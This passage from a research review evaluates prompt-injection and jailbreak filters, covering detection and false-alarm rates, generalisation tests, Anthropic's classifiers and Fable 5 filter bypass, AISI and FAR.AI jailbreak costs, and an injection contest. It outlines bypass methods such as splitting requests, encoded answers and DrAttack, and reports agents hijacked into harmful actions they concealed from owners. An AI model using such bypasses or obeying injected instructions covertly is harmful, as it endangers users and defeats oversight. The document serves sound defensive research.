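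Zhang and colleagues used a different collection of injections. Llama Guard let all of them through, SelfDefend, another filter built on a language model, let through 19%, and SelfGrader let through 5%. So a filter designed to detect jailbreaks can also detect most injections, at least in a fixed set.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested models specifically as injection filters, using 150 injections and 150 harmless prompts. Gemma4-8B, a general model, detected 83% of the injections when it reasoned before answering, and it flagged none of the harmless prompts. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 69% for the best general model in *BELLS-O*, because the injections differ, but it suggests that general models can detect injections considerably better than their *BELLS-O* scores imply.

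Small changes to the instruction affect accuracy even when the task stays the same. Waibl and colleagues tried three instructions on the set of harmful prompts, one a single line and two longer and closer to a policy. Between the short instruction and one of the longer ones, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 86.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 74.5% to 84.5%. The benchmark used the short instruction for every general model, so it understates what Claude Sonnet 4.6 can do.

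In SelfGrader, the choice of question mainly affects the balance between misses and false alarms. Removing the question about how benign a prompt is raised the share of harmless prompts it blocked from 1.9% to 29.3%. Removing the question about malice instead raised the share of attacks that got through from 2.5% to 48.5%.

A filter's coverage therefore depends on what it checks for, much as RASP's coverage depends on which rules a vendor has written. Adding a check is easier than adding a RASP rule, since the operator of a general model can describe the check in a sentence. But no formal grammar determines the result of that check, as SQL's grammar does for a rule about SQL injection.

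### False alarms in ordinary traffic

Tests usually contain at least as many attacks as harmless prompts, or not far fewer, whereas nearly all real requests are harmless. Suppose an application receives a million requests, of which 0.1% are attacks, and its filter has a 95% detection rate and a 2% false-positive rate:

- attacks flagged = 1,000 × 0.95 = 950
- harmless requests flagged = 999,000 × 0.02 = 19,980
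- precision = 950 / (950 + 19,980) = 4.5%

The filter has stopped nearly every attack, but about 21 of every 22 alarms are false. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for precision to reach 50%.

A false-alarm rate of 2% is realistic for some filters. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.8%, though more than half of these prompts came from a set designed to provoke wrongful refusals. On another set of harmless prompts, *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports rates of 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service, 0.6% for PromptGuard and 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. A filter with a low rate isn't necessarily more accurate, since a filter that flags very little will raise few false alarms.

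Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* shows the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. It compares the built-in filters of three unnamed cloud platforms, all set to their strictest level, using 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks that had worked before. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells products for protecting AI systems and so benefits if the platforms' own filters look inadequate. The researchers finished their tests before 10 March 2025, so the platforms may have changed a good deal since.

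The last column applies each platform's rates to the same million requests.

| Platform | Jailbreaks blocked by the input filter | Harmless prompts blocked | Precision if 0.1% of requests are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 0.1% | 35% |
| 2 | 91% | 0.6% | 13% |
| 3 | 92% | 13.1% | 0.7% |

Platform 3 blocked only two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 but wrongly blocked 125 more harmless prompts. Mathematics questions accounted for 95 of Platform 3's 131 false alarms. Its 13% false-alarm rate is therefore unlikely to apply to a shop's chatbot, which would rarely receive such questions, or to a homework assistant, which would receive little else. Each of the three input filters wrongly blocked at least one request to review ordinary code.

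RASP products have raised few false alarms, with none from Contrast's product and rates below 1% for the two that Yang and colleagues tested. The best guardrails match these figures on plainly harmless prompts, but not when a harmless request looks unusual, as the results for disguised requests show. A RASP agent that checks the structure of a query can ignore strange-looking input that leaves that structure unchanged.

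An operator could send everything the first filter flags to a second one. In the example, a second filter with the same rates would leave about 900 real alarms and 400 false ones, a precision of 69%. This assumes that the two filters make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if both react to code or role play.

It is also hard to show that a filter's false-positive rate is low enough. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts in *BELLS-O*, but Waibl and colleagues point out that its true rate could still be as high as 1.3%. At that rate, the filter would raise almost 13,000 false alarms in a million requests, and its precision would be about 7%. Contrast's perfect score has the same limitation, since a test with 657 harmless payloads can't rule out a rate of 0.6%. By the same statistical method, a filter would have to process about 3,800 harmless prompts without a false alarm to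 show that its rate is below 0.1%.

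## Tests of guardrails on attacks unlike their training data

A guardrail can score well on a benchmark without having learned to recognise a type of attack. It may have learned only what its training examples look like, which is enough if the benchmark's examples look similar. SqlCheck avoided this problem because it tests a query's structure and needs no training data. Several studies in 2026 tested trained classifiers on text unlike their training data. Most found large drops in performance, but one detector hardly got worse.

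### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Developers usually pool several collections of prompts, set aside a random share for testing and train on the rest, so every collection appears in both the training and test sets. Suppose the harmless examples include thousands of emails from the energy company Enron and the malicious ones are role-play jailbreaks. A classifier could get nearly every test prompt right by learning that emails are harmless and role play is malicious, but that rule would not help it find an injection hidden in an email.

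Leave-one-dataset-out testing takes this shortcut away:

1. Set aside one whole dataset.
2. Train the classifier on all the others.
3. Test it on the dataset set aside.
4. Repeat until each dataset has been left out once, then compare the combined results with those from a random split.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied this method to 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract secrets and harmless text. Six are entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a classifier can label prompts from these 11 correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from. The main classifier was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Its inputs came from the internal activity of an open language model as it processed each prompt.

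Fomin measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a classifier gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless prompt. Guessing would give 0.5. With Llama 3.1 8B as the underlying model, the AUC was 0.996 on the random split and 0.912 with each dataset left out in turn. The classifier ranked about 9% of such pairs wrongly, compared with 0.4% on the random split. Across four underlying models, the AUC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

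The combined figure may exaggerate the drop, because it compares scores from separately trained classifiers whose scales may differ. But accuracy also fell on individual datasets, from 99.5% to 79.4% on a set of attempts to extract a password and from 94.5% to 69.1% on a mixed set of attacks and harmless prompts. On another mixed set it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

To find out what the classifier relied on, Fomin broke the language model's internal activity into many separate features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. A feature that signals attacks in general should keep its weight in the classifier whichever dataset is missing. For each feature, Fomin calculated

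retention = lowest value of (weight with one dataset left out / weight with all datasets)

and counted it as a dataset shortcut if its retention was below one half. By this measure, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts with Llama 3.1 8B, and 22 (44%) were with Gemma 3 27B. Other cut-offs give shares from 14% to 56%. The shortcuts may not be what caused the drop, however. When Fomin removed the 14 found with Llama, the AUC changed by only 0.001, because other features made up for them.

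Fomin also left out whole categories of attack, which is a closer test of whether the classifier had learned to recognise a category in general. Accuracy on indirect injection was 62.3% with one of the three collections left out and 61.6% with all three left out. The difference would have been much larger if training on some collections had helped the classifier detect the others, so it had apparently learned little from one collection that applied to another. The result for jailbreaks was similar. Only accuracy on plainly harmful requests fell substantially, from 71.1% to 44.6%.

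Several ready-made detectors also did poorly on indirect injection, although their developers may have trained them on some of the same data.

| Detector | Indirect injections detected | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as a judge | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| deepset's detector | over 99.9% | 82.4% |
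| Fomin's classifier, strict threshold | 53.1% | 3.7% |

The judge's result depends heavily on its instructions. In a smaller test with four wordings of those instructions, it detected between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, but the wording that detected 93% also flagged 91% of one set of harmless emails.

Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard cannot take descriptions of an agent's tools as input, so Fomin left them out of a separate test of injections that arrive in tool results. In that test, the judge detected 21.5% of the attacks and Fomin's own classifier detected 91.5%. The classifier's result is less reassuring because the same method built on Qwen 3.5 2B detected none of these attacks.

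### Withholding a type of attack

Fomin's datasets differ in many ways, which makes it hard to tell what the classifier failed to recognise. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, used a more controlled set of 5,441 synthetic prompts. In many collections, malicious instructions tend to appear in the same place or use words such as "ignore" that harmless prompts lack. Akhi put harmless and malicious instructions in the same positions and gave them overlapping vocabulary, so that neither position nor wording alone would identify the malicious ones.

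Akhi then trained DeBERTa, a small language model often adapted for classification. On a random split, it classified every prompt correctly. In another test, Akhi withheld three types of attack from training: encoded instructions, instructions split into pieces, and instructions in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, not far above the 66% achievable by labelling every prompt malicious. The classifier still detected every attack of the types it had trained on, and 88% of the instructions split into pieces, but only 18% of the encoded ones. The test had eight attacks in other languages, too few to support a conclusion.

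Neither more examples of the familiar attacks nor a larger version of DeBERTa made a consistent difference. But when Akhi added 24 encoded and split attacks to the training data, accuracy on a test containing those two types of attack and harmless prompts rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. The classifier's detection rate for attacks in encodings it had not trained on also rose, from 23% to 96%.

With the same 24 examples, the guardrail also flagged 91% of harmless encoded prompts, up from 8%. It had learned to treat encoding itself as an attack, as PIGuard seemed to do in Waibl and colleagues' benchmark.

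ProtectAI v2, a released detector also based on DeBERTa, had the highest accuracy on Akhi's main test, at 93.6%. It caught all 300 encoded attacks but also flagged 88% of the harmless encoded prompts. Of 60 injections that people wrote for deepset's public collection, ProtectAI v2 detected 37% and Akhi's classifier 22%. Deepset's own detector, which was trained on other prompts from that collection, detected 98% but flagged 79% of the harmless prompts in Akhi's main test.

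A developer can therefore extend a classifier to a new type of attack with a couple of dozen examples, which is probably less work than writing a new RASP hook. But the classifier may learn a much broader rule than intended, so the training data also needs harmless examples in the same format. Akhi proposes adding these in later work.

### Instructions inside ordinary documents

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three released detectors without retraining them, along with a general model acting as a judge. For each one, Biswas chose the threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts in a collection of direct injections, then kept that threshold for every other test. An operator who tested a filter on simple prompts and then used it to check documents would be in much the same position.

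The table gives the percentage of attacks that each detector missed. The last two rows give the percentage of harmless text that it flagged.

| Type of text | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | Qwen 2.5 7B as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | 54.8 | 53.2 | 83.7 | 31.2 |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6 | 1.0 | 8.3 | 8.1 |
| Harmful instruction in a document | 65.0 | 21.7 | 90.0 | 46.7 |
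| Innocuous instruction in a document | 69.3 | 69.3 | 96.7 | 80.5 |
| Harmless documents | 39.7 | 14.5 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Harmless prompts with trigger words | 46.0 | 19.2 | 13.0 | 2.9 |

All four did well on jailbreaks, which Biswas considers close to what the released detectors were designed to catch. But they all did badly when an instruction in a document changed the model's task without containing anything harmful, for instance by telling it to answer in another language.

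These misses matter because they include injections that work. About two in five of the injections in documents worked against two small open models that had no other defence. ProtectAI v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 let through between 53% and 68% of those that worked.

Biswas's main result is that the detectors were highly confident that the attacks they missed were safe. Confidence here means one minus the detector's attack score. Averaged over the missed attacks, it was at least 0.99 for every detector and type of attack for which Biswas calculated it. This is largely because the thresholds were very low. The larger Prompt Guard 2 had a threshold of 0.004, so its confidence that a missed attack was safe had to be above 0.996. The result is still useful to an operator who plans to have people review borderline cases, since hardly any of the missed attacks would look borderline on the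 detectors' usual scale.

The AUC better indicates whether a different threshold would help. On innocuous instructions in documents, it was 0.42 for ProtectAI v2 and 0.63 and 0.59 for the two Prompt Guards, so no threshold would have separated attacks from harmless documents well. The judge's AUC was 0.91, which means it mostly ranked attacks above harmless documents, but it missed 80.5% of the attacks because the threshold set on direct prompts was too high to catch most of them. An operator could have caught many more by choosing the threshold on similar documents.

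The text around an injection can also hide it. ProtectAI v2 gave innocuous instructions an average score of 0.523 on their own and 0.070 inside a document. Length did not explain the drop, since the score was 0.600 with 600 characters of meaningless padding around the instruction and 0.007 with the same amount of coherent text.

### One threshold for three families of attack

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) shows how a threshold can work against one attack and fail against another. It describes a small filter that runs on the operator's own hardware. The filter converts each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and a classifier turns these into a score between 0 and 1. The filter blocks any prompt that scores at least 0.25.

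The researchers trained the classifier on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, then tested it on three families of jailbreak. GCG adds optimised nonsense to a harmful request, Base64 writes the request in a standard encoding, and DrAttack breaks it up inside harmless-looking text.

| Family | Attacks | Average score | Blocked at 0.25 | Blocked at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 60 | 0.79 | 100% | 100% |
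| Base64 | 100 | 0.63 | 100% | 100% |
| DrAttack | 60 | 0.05 | 0% | 100% |

These three families were new only to the classifier. Before the classifier scores a prompt, another step in the filter looks for signs of all three and decodes Base64. Without that step, the filter blocked only 7% of the Base64 attacks.

According to Ahmed and colleagues, the lower threshold cost nothing in false alarms, because none of 2,000 harmless prompts scored above 0.027. But this conflicts with the detection rate of 95.9% and precision of 95.2% that they report at 0.25. In a test with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, close to the mix they used, those figures would mean:

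- harmful prompts blocked = 1,000 × 0.959 = 959
- all prompts blocked = 959 / 0.952 = 1,007
- harmless prompts blocked = 1,007 − 959 = 48

The filter flagged about 5% of harmless prompts at a threshold of 0.25. Lowering the threshold can only add to the prompts it blocks, so the false-positive rate at 0.03 should be at least 5%, not zero. The published scores for DrAttack also conflict. Ahmed and colleagues put most of them between 0.019 and 0.023, which even a threshold of 0.03 would miss. It is therefore unknown how many harmless prompts the filter would block at a threshold low enough to catch DrAttack.

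Even if the table is right, one threshold can't suit every type of attack, because the score depends on how much a prompt resembles the harmful prompts in the training data. Nonsense at the end of a request leaves the request recognisable, so the score stays high. DrAttack surrounds the request with text that could come from a researcher or a teacher, and the score drops almost to the level of harmless prompts. A threshold low enough to catch DrAttack would also flag real questions from researchers and teachers.

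Ahmed and colleagues suggest using the lower threshold only for prompts with phrases typical of DrAttack. The filter would then have to recognise the type of attack before choosing the threshold. Legitimate users also write these phrases, and the 2,000 harmless prompts would not have exposed this problem well because they came from the same collection as the harmless training prompts.

### Harmless prompts that sound like attacks

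Guardrails can flag harmless prompts because they contain words common in prompt injections, such as "ignore" in a question about how to make a program ignore spaces. Researchers call this over-defence. In Biswas's test, ProtectAI v2 flagged nearly half of the 339 harmless prompts containing such words.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, looked for over-defence in detectors that appear almost perfect on familiar data. The best of the three types they trained, again a version of DeBERTa, had an F-score of 0.988 and flagged only 1.2% of familiar harmless prompts. But it flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts about subjects such as security and system instructions, which came from public collections, and 48% of 600 harmless prompts that the researchers wrote to resemble attacks. Most applications receive few prompts like these, so their false-positive rates would be much lower, but a help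 desk for a security product might receive many.

Shire and Kim found no threshold for any of the three types of detector that kept the F-score at 0.95 or higher and flagged at most 10% of the public security prompts. The lowest average false-positive rate that any of them reached was 23%. In one run, DeBERTa scored 32% of the difficult harmless prompts at 0.9 or above and 63% at 0.1 or below, which left few in between for a change of threshold to affect.

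Attack-like vocabulary seems to cause some of the false alarms. A simple list of keywords and phrases detected only 3.5% of the attacks in the main test but flagged 23% of the difficult harmless prompts. Shire and Kim then added harmless prompts with attack-like wording to the training data. This nearly eliminated false alarms on the prompts they had written themselves, but the false alarm rate on public prompts stayed well above 10%. The detectors seem to have learned the specific examples better than harmless text in general, as with attacks.

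The three types of detector did much better on obfuscated attacks, catching between 97% and 99% of those that used swapped characters, look-alike letters or invisible characters. But Shire and Kim point out that the detectors' training data included the same kinds of disguise. When Akhi withheld encoded attacks from training, detection fell to 18%. A claim that a filter resists obfuscation therefore means little unless its developers also say which disguises were in its training data.

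The choice of test can change which detector performs best. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained several types of detector on three public collections and tested them on three sets of unfamiliar prompts. Adapted language models did best on familiar data and on an unfamiliar set that mixed harmful requests with ordinary instructions. On another set, which paired injections with harmless prompts containing trigger words, a much simpler model based on word and word-pair frequencies was unexpectedly competitive.

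They also wrote rules that add points for suspicious features and subtract 1.2 for signs of a harmless context. An order to disregard earlier instructions, for example, adds 3.6. Combining these rules with an adapted language model brought small gains on only some of the sets.

### A detector that transferred well

*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports far better results on unfamiliar data. Its detector compares each input with the instruction that should take priority over it, which is the user's request when the input is a tool result and the developer's instructions when it is a user's prompt. It uses the underlying model's attention between the two texts to decide whether the input contains a conflicting instruction, a compatible one or none. For example, a grammar tool's advice to simplify a sentence is compatible with a request for help with an essay, so it should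 not set off an alarm.

Jia and colleagues used GPT-4o to write a benchmark of 80 simulated agents in eight fields, such as coding and shopping. They trained AlignSentinel on eight agents in each field and tested it on the other two. With Qwen3 8B as the underlying model, the better of two versions missed at most 1% of attacks in any field and flagged at most 1% of harmless inputs. Training on four fields and testing on the other four gave nearly the same result. Prompt Guard 2, which Fomin had left out of the test with tool results, missed 70% to 100% of the attacks in tool results in this benchmark.

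AlignSentinel also did well on two existing benchmarks: IHEval, which other researchers wrote, and OpenPromptInjection, which two of AlignSentinel's developers had helped to write. With Qwen3 8B, it missed at most 5% of the attacks and flagged at most 3% of the harmless inputs. With two other underlying models, it missed at most 10% of the attacks and flagged at most 6% of the harmless inputs.

The table compares what the studies changed between training, or setting the threshold, and testing.

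| Study | What was unfamiliar | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fomin | A whole dataset | AUC 0.996 | AUC 0.912 |
| Akhi | Three types of attack | 100% accuracy | 75.5% accuracy |
| Biswas, larger Prompt Guard 2 | Innocuous instructions in documents | 53.2% missed | 69.3% missed |
| Shire and Kim, DeBERTa | Public harmless prompts on security and similar subjects | 1.2% flagged | 31.4% flagged |
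| Jia and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | Two existing benchmarks | At most 1% missed | At most 5% missed |

These differences explain part of the disagreement. The new agents and fields differed only mildly from the training data, because GPT-4o had written all the text by similar procedures. Jia and colleagues also trained an ordinary text classifier on the same data, without showing it the user's request. It missed no indirect injections in five of the eight fields and at most 17% in the others, so that part of the test was fairly easy.

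The results on the existing benchmarks are stronger evidence, because testing on them amounts to leaving a whole dataset out of training, as Fomin did. But Jia and colleagues report no results for the encoded attacks that defeated Akhi's classifier, or for the security questions that caused many false alarms in Shire and Kim's test.

The rest of the difference may come from how AlignSentinel uses the task. It treats the user's request as a specification, much as SqlCheck treats the programmer's part of a query, but a trained classifier rather than a grammar decides whether the input fits. Access to the task is probably not enough, since the language model behind Fomin's classifier had also processed the whole conversation. Unlike Fomin, Jia and colleagues trained their classifier to compare instructions with the task. Their training data included compatible and conflicting instructions with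 similar wording, which makes vocabulary a poor way to tell them apart.

Jia and colleagues also optimised injections to get past AlignSentinel. The share of injections it missed rose from zero to between 5% and 8%, but the optimised injections were less than half as effective against the underlying models. This is the best evidence so far against the prediction that guardrails will keep missing attacks that differ from familiar ones only in form. However, the attack ran for only 50 optimisation steps per injection. A leave-one-dataset-out test on Fomin's 18 datasets would show whether AlignSentinel's advantage holds for a wider range of attacks and harmless text.

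## Red-team programmes and incidents in deployed systems

Jia and colleagues gave their automated attack 50 steps to improve each injection. A person who attacks a guardrail for money may spend days on it, and can invent a new approach when one fails. AI companies now pay outsiders to attack their models in this way, a practice they call red-teaming. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that most published defences failed against attackers who adapted to them. Some of the guardrails that have held up best cover only a few subjects by design.

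### Filters for a few kinds of weapon

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced filters of this kind in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Developers write a "constitution", a list of rules about what the filter should block and allow. They then generate artificial examples of both and train classifiers on them. The rules in Anthropic's main tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This filter would not stop a request for help with tax fraud, which the main model would have to refuse based on its own training.

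The original design had one classifier for prompts and another that received only the model's answers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that this design refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs. They also had people try to break it by finding a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about such weapons. Researchers call a jailbreak universal if it works on most of the harmful requests in a subject. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as serious if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the relevant detail that an unguarded model would give.

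The testing showed that attackers could split a request into harmless-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who also had the question. The second method is a practical case of the problem Glukhov and colleagues described, in which the user and the model share a code that the filter lacks.

Disguises make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49% and 32% under two such attacks. A forbidden answer obtained this way is therefore more likely to be wrong. However, the difference between the two attacks suggests that a patient attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

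Anthropic's researchers responded with a single classifier that checks each part of the answer together with the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues' strict result doesn't cover this arrangement. The researchers then split the work into two stages to save money. A cheap classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a better one, which decides what to block.

| Design | Red-team queries | Serious jailbreaks | Per million queries |
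|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One filter for prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Prompt and answer together, in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The rate of serious jailbreaks fell by half, but the counts are small. At the original rate, 226,000 queries would turn up about four serious jailbreaks on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The two newer designs together provide stronger evidence of a drop, with seven serious jailbreaks where 15 would be expected at the original rate. However, the researchers changed the questions and the rewards before testing the two-stage design, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

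The final version adds a probe, a very simple classifier whose input is the main model's internal activity as it generates text. The probe works inside the model, much as a RASP agent works inside an application, and it adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the probe's input. It still has to learn from examples, like any other classifier.

In a trial on real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of requests. Even if every alarm was false, its false-positive rate can't be much higher than that. If one request in a thousand were an attack, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would be low enough for half the alarms to be real, and the system's rate is below that. But requests for help with these weapons are presumably much rarer than one in a thousand, so most of the alarms may still be false.

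The final system also costs less than a fortieth as much to run as the first classifier that checked prompt and answer together, which itself cost about half as much again as the original design. If the original's 23% is the right starting point, the added cost is now roughly

23% × 1.5 / 40 = 0.9%

In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack on the final system got all eight questions answered in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. That is a strong result, but people outside the bounty programme have done better against similar systems. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts with automated tools found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design, though it took substantial effort. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

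### Wider coverage on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic applied the same approach to more subjects when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The launch announcement listed cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). If a filter flagged a request on one of these subjects, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user received a notice.

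A fourth subject was the development of advanced AI models. The programmer Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying that it would make Fable 5 less effective at this work without telling the user, and that it estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic later dropped the secrecy, and its page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* now lists a narrow set of these tasks among those visibly sent to another model. According to the same page, the filters also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a document that somebody else wrote can cause a switch.

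Wider coverage brought many more false alarms. Anthropic reported at launch that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, compared with 0.05% of traffic for the weapons filter. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one session can contain many requests. Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, which lowered the model's scores on scientific benchmarks. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that its accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% where the filters intervened.

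Much of this came from the written rules rather than the limits of the technology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company rewrote the biology filter's constitution with expert advice, specified the harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, switches caused by biology questions fell by about 85%. Most questions about symptoms or laboratory results should now get through. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, because the same knowledge can help someone develop a drug or make a weapon. Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally caught such requests, but gave no detection rate.

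The cybersecurity filter failed more publicly. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that demonstrated how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and placed export controls on the model on 12 June, three days after its launch. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

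According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. The company had set the filter to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it judged that the bypass had let through only requests within that margin. This conclusion is convenient for Anthropic, but the company supports it by naming the other models, some of which come from competitors.

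The repair, a retrained classifier, came quickly and blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Akhi's classifier likewise started flagging harmless encoded prompts after it learned to catch encoded attacks.

By September, Anthropic had again changed what the filter blocks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the next version, explains that any user may now ask the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The filter still blocks searches in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need because they often don't have the source. So some of what counted as a bypass in June may have been permitted by September. The test for SQL injection doesn't depend on a company's policy, so a missed SQL injection is much easier to recognise as a failure.

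Before Fable 5 launched, an external bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, and an outside partner found that the model complied with no harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with or without any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. However, AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic considers complete prevention probably impossible, so its stated aim is to make universal jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

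### Hours of protection in one subject, minutes in another

AISI's tests are the closest thing to a field measure of class coverage, because its staff attack many companies' systems and record how long the attacks take. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reports universal jailbreaks for every system the institute had tested, though the effort required varied between systems.

| Subject and system | Expert time to a successful attack |
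|---|---|
| Biological misuse, earlier of two leading systems | 10 minutes |
| Biological misuse, system released six months later | More than 7 hours |
| Biological misuse, comparison between subjects | About 5 hours |
| Other harmful content, comparison between subjects | About 10 minutes |
| Hacking advice, OpenAI's newest chatbot in May 2026 | About 6 hours |

The first two rows come from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A publicly known method broke the earlier system, while breaking the later system required a new method. The comparison between subjects comes from *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of AISI's red team. The last figure comes from The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

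These times are rough, since a team can be lucky or unlucky and gets better with practice, but a 30-fold gap between subjects is too large to dismiss on those grounds. AISI also found that the same model could take far longer to break for biological misuse than for other requests, so the gap doesn't come only from comparing different companies.

The pattern resembles the OpenMRS result, except that the RASP product prevented nothing outside injection, while a chatbot's training still makes it refuse many requests on subjects that have no special filter. This protection is weak, however. Ten minutes is hardly an obstacle for an expert, and AISI found that some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

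AISI's account mostly suggests that this unevenness reflects where providers chose to put their effort, rather than what filters are able to do. It attributes the strength of safeguards to the effort companies put into building, testing and deploying them, and notes that some monitoring models cover only one category of request. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. When AISI compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks from an earlier public contest, of the kind described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

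*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a July 2026 comparison between companies by the research non-profit FAR.AI, points the same way. It estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four models. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into building blocks and recombined them automatically. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), covers 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided combinations across five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A combination counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

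Finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that worked in every subject cost $58, and finding one for cyber threats alone cost $24. Finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by the same method would cost more than $14,000, if one exists. These figures apply to someone who searches at random with FAR.AI's tools. On some models, expert guidance produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks, so a skilled attacker would probably pay less.

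FAR.AI concludes that "security today is a choice, not a limit of technology", because every weakness it found has a known defence that some company already uses. This is a persuasive explanation of the differences between companies. All four models have the same difficulty telling a vaccine researcher from someone making a weapon, so that difficulty can't explain why one costs at least 200 times as much to break as another.

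The argument is weaker for differences between subjects. AISI points out that a provider can block a subject with few harmless uses without annoying many people. Cybersecurity has many harmless uses, since defenders look for the same flaws as attackers. Anthropic's help page indicates that the company's false-positive rates are lowest for biology, distillation and AI development, and does not list cybersecurity among them.

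Spending therefore seems to determine whether a subject gets a filter that takes hours to defeat, while the overlap between harmful and harmless requests determines how many legitimate users the provider turns away. Fable 5 shows that a company can extend strong filters from weapons to hacking if it is willing to turn those users away. Probably no provider would do so for every subject on which a model might do harm.

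### Public contests in prompt injection

A list of forbidden subjects does little to stop prompt injection, because the injected instruction may be as ordinary as marking an email as read. The evidence here comes mostly from contests in which people try to hijack AI agents, which are models that can use tools to carry out tasks.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such contest. The security company Gray Swan ran it with AISI and several AI companies, and offered $40,000 in prizes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, which covered office and household tools, programming, and control of a computer through its screen. In each scenario, the attacker wrote part of an email, file or web page that the agent would read. To succeed, the attacker usually had to make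 the agent take a specified harmful action and not reveal it in its final reply.

Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures leave out many harmful actions, because an attempt counted as a success only if the agent's reply did not reveal what it had done. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the condition on the reply. An owner who reads the reply might notice the others, but possibly after the agent has already done something like send money.

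For coverage, the number of scenarios matters as much as the number of attempts. In the final results, attackers succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 320 per scenario. It may also be vulnerable in the other 24 scenarios, because successes against every model kept growing in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

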